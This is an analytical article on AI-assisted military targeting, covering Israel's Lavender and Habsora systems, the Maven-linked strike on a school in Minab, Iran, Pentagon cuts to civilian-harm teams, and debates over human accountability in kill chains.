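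### The Israeli systems in Gaza

Israel's forces faced the same problem earlier and for longer. Their systems in Gaza reportedly include Habsora ("the Gospel"), which proposes buildings as targets, and Lavender, which lists people suspected of being militants. According to Arab News, analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day, more than 700 times the earlier rate.

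The best-known claims about Lavender come from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. He reported that Lavender listed some 37,000 people, that its error rate was about 10 per cent and that approvals took about 20 seconds. The Israeli military called the figures "baseless in fact" and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, which helps human analysts and does not replace them. No independent body has published a count that could settle the dispute.

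The Cove's article argues that a proper procedure is needed regardless of the dispute over whether operators had 20 seconds or 200 and whether the error rate was 10 per cent or 1. That is right, since even the lower error rate would put 370 wrong people on a list of 37,000. However, the difference between 20 and 200 seconds matters a great deal for judging what happened. In 20 seconds an officer can confirm little more than that the name on the screen is the name in the request, while 200 might allow a look at the evidence behind it.

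The number of proposals alone does not explain such short checks, if they happened. Reviewing 100 proposals a day for 30 minutes each takes 50 reviewer-hours, or about two reviewers on duty around the clock. An army that spends 20 seconds on each proposal has either decided that a longer check is not worthwhile or never decided how long a check should take.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times counts more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, while UN and Iranian officials have said at least 168 people died. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard navy base, on land that had once been part of the base.

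The Pentagon has not officially disclosed whether AI played a part. More than 120 House Democrats asked about Maven on 12 March. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The available information comes from officials who took part in the inquiry and spoke to reporters anonymously.

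They described a series of small failures. The military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite pictures had shown separate walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and painted walls in 2018. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Staff entered the old listing into Maven with the other candidates, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed it, partly because of the cuts and partly because Centcom had chosen not to involve the team in planning.

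Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why staff had expected this. Maven brings together more than 150 sources on one screen, which could easily give the impression that the system has compared them. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its deficiencies, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. The company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore feasible, and before February the crew would have known that Maven lacked it from one line in their page on known failures. The new function brings a risk if staff start to treat the absence of a warning as clearance.

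None of this shows that software decided to attack a school (The New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, 2026). A full inquiry would need to settle at least the following.

| Question | Where the answer lies | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| When did anyone last check the database entry? | The entry's history, and the analyst's remarks from 2019 | Whether the error was there before Maven touched it |
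| What did Maven show? | The software version, its inputs and a replay of that day's list | Whether it raised the site's priority, and whether the age of the entry was visible |
| Who examined the site, and for how long? | Login records, the images people opened, interviews | Whether any approval included verification |
| Who left the civilian-harm team out, and why? | Planning orders and staffing decisions | How far up the responsibility goes |
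| Would the strike have happened without the software? | A blind trial | Whether to change the software, the timetable or both |

For the blind trial, investigators could give 100 target files, including Minab and several other outdated ones, to teams that don't know the case. Half the teams would use Maven and half the older methods, and some teams in each half would have minutes while others had hours. If every hurried team misses the school and most of the unhurried ones catch it, the timetable contributed more to the error than the software did. If the teams with Maven miss it even when they have hours, staff are trusting the system to do a check it doesn't do.

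In September, without waiting for the Pentagon, a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this went beyond negligence. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike on Minab and another at Lamerd, which killed 22 people, amounted to the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. The mission's findings are not legally binding. A court case against a commander would depend on what he or she knew or should have known, and the database history and login records are the best evidence of that.

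### The people who would have checked

The gap in Centcom's team was part of wider cuts to the Pentagon's work on protecting civilians. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. The next year the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and decided to set up a centre for analysis and training, which federal law now requires it to run. Hegseth later dismantled most of the teams that did this work, cutting their staff by roughly 90 per cent to fewer than 20 people.

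In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported on what remained. According to Military Times, the report found that staff had left or moved to other jobs, funding had ended for the platform that held data on civilian harm, and the senior steering committee had stopped meeting. All three harm the use of AI. Without staff, nobody reviews a target list before a strike. Without the data platform, nobody can measure whether Maven's proposals go wrong more or less often than people's. Without the committee, there is no senior officer to act on any pattern that someone finds.

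As far as the public accounts show, the review did not address AI specifically. It also does not prove that a full team would have saved the school, and the officials were unsure whether the usual checks would have raised questions about Minab. The case for the team is that nobody else in the chain was responsible for mapping the civilians around a target.

Witnesses at the September congressional hearing proposed modest changes. Klasing, of Amnesty, wanted the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties to state whether AI contributed to an incident, which the law does not currently require. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, wanted reviews of whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets. He also said that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. At Minab, using such a tool to check the old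 entry against the 2017 satellite images might have done more good than producing a target list faster.

### Who made the decision

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, said in March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. He was describing the campaign as a whole and named no systems. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Centcom, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision on Minab too. Both may well be right, since people approved the list and launch crews fired the missiles.

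That assurance matters less than it seems to, because the last person in the chain may not have had the information to make a real decision. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, calls the general problem "distributed agency". Many people and linked systems shape a military decision, including those who prepared the data years earlier, and each step narrows what the next person can see. The last person can then have no real influence on the decision and still take the blame, which shields the rest of the system. The hearing raised the same worry about the approval button, and here it applies to a whole headquarters.

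Kill chains have traditionally included analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, but adding people gives no protection if they all work from the same database entry. Suppose six people each have a 50 per cent chance of noticing that a site is a school. All six will miss it only 1.6 per cent of the time if they look at different evidence, but about half the time if they all read the same entry.

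The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov is the standard example of a final human decision that made a difference. In 1983 a warning system reported five American missiles, and he did not report the alert as a confirmed attack because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds. He was relying on knowledge of American strategy that did not come from the screen. A commander who has ninety seconds to review someone else's list rarely has such independent knowledge.

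Bode's account has its own weakness, because it can excuse everyone. If agency lies in the links between people and machines, a lawyer can always blame another link. Bode does not want that result, and asks militaries to map how each task is divided between people and machines and to keep people capable of acting. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that AI leaves human responsibility unchanged but makes people feel it less, which can make them more willing to use force.

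The practical remedy for both problems is to record who is responsible for each step before the strike. For a building, the order would state which officer last looked at a picture of it, and when, and that officer would answer for the statement. Any entry without a picture from the past 30 days would drop off the target list automatically until someone had looked at a recent one. On the first day of a war, this would delay strikes on some genuine headquarters by a day or so, and a few of the officers in them would escape.
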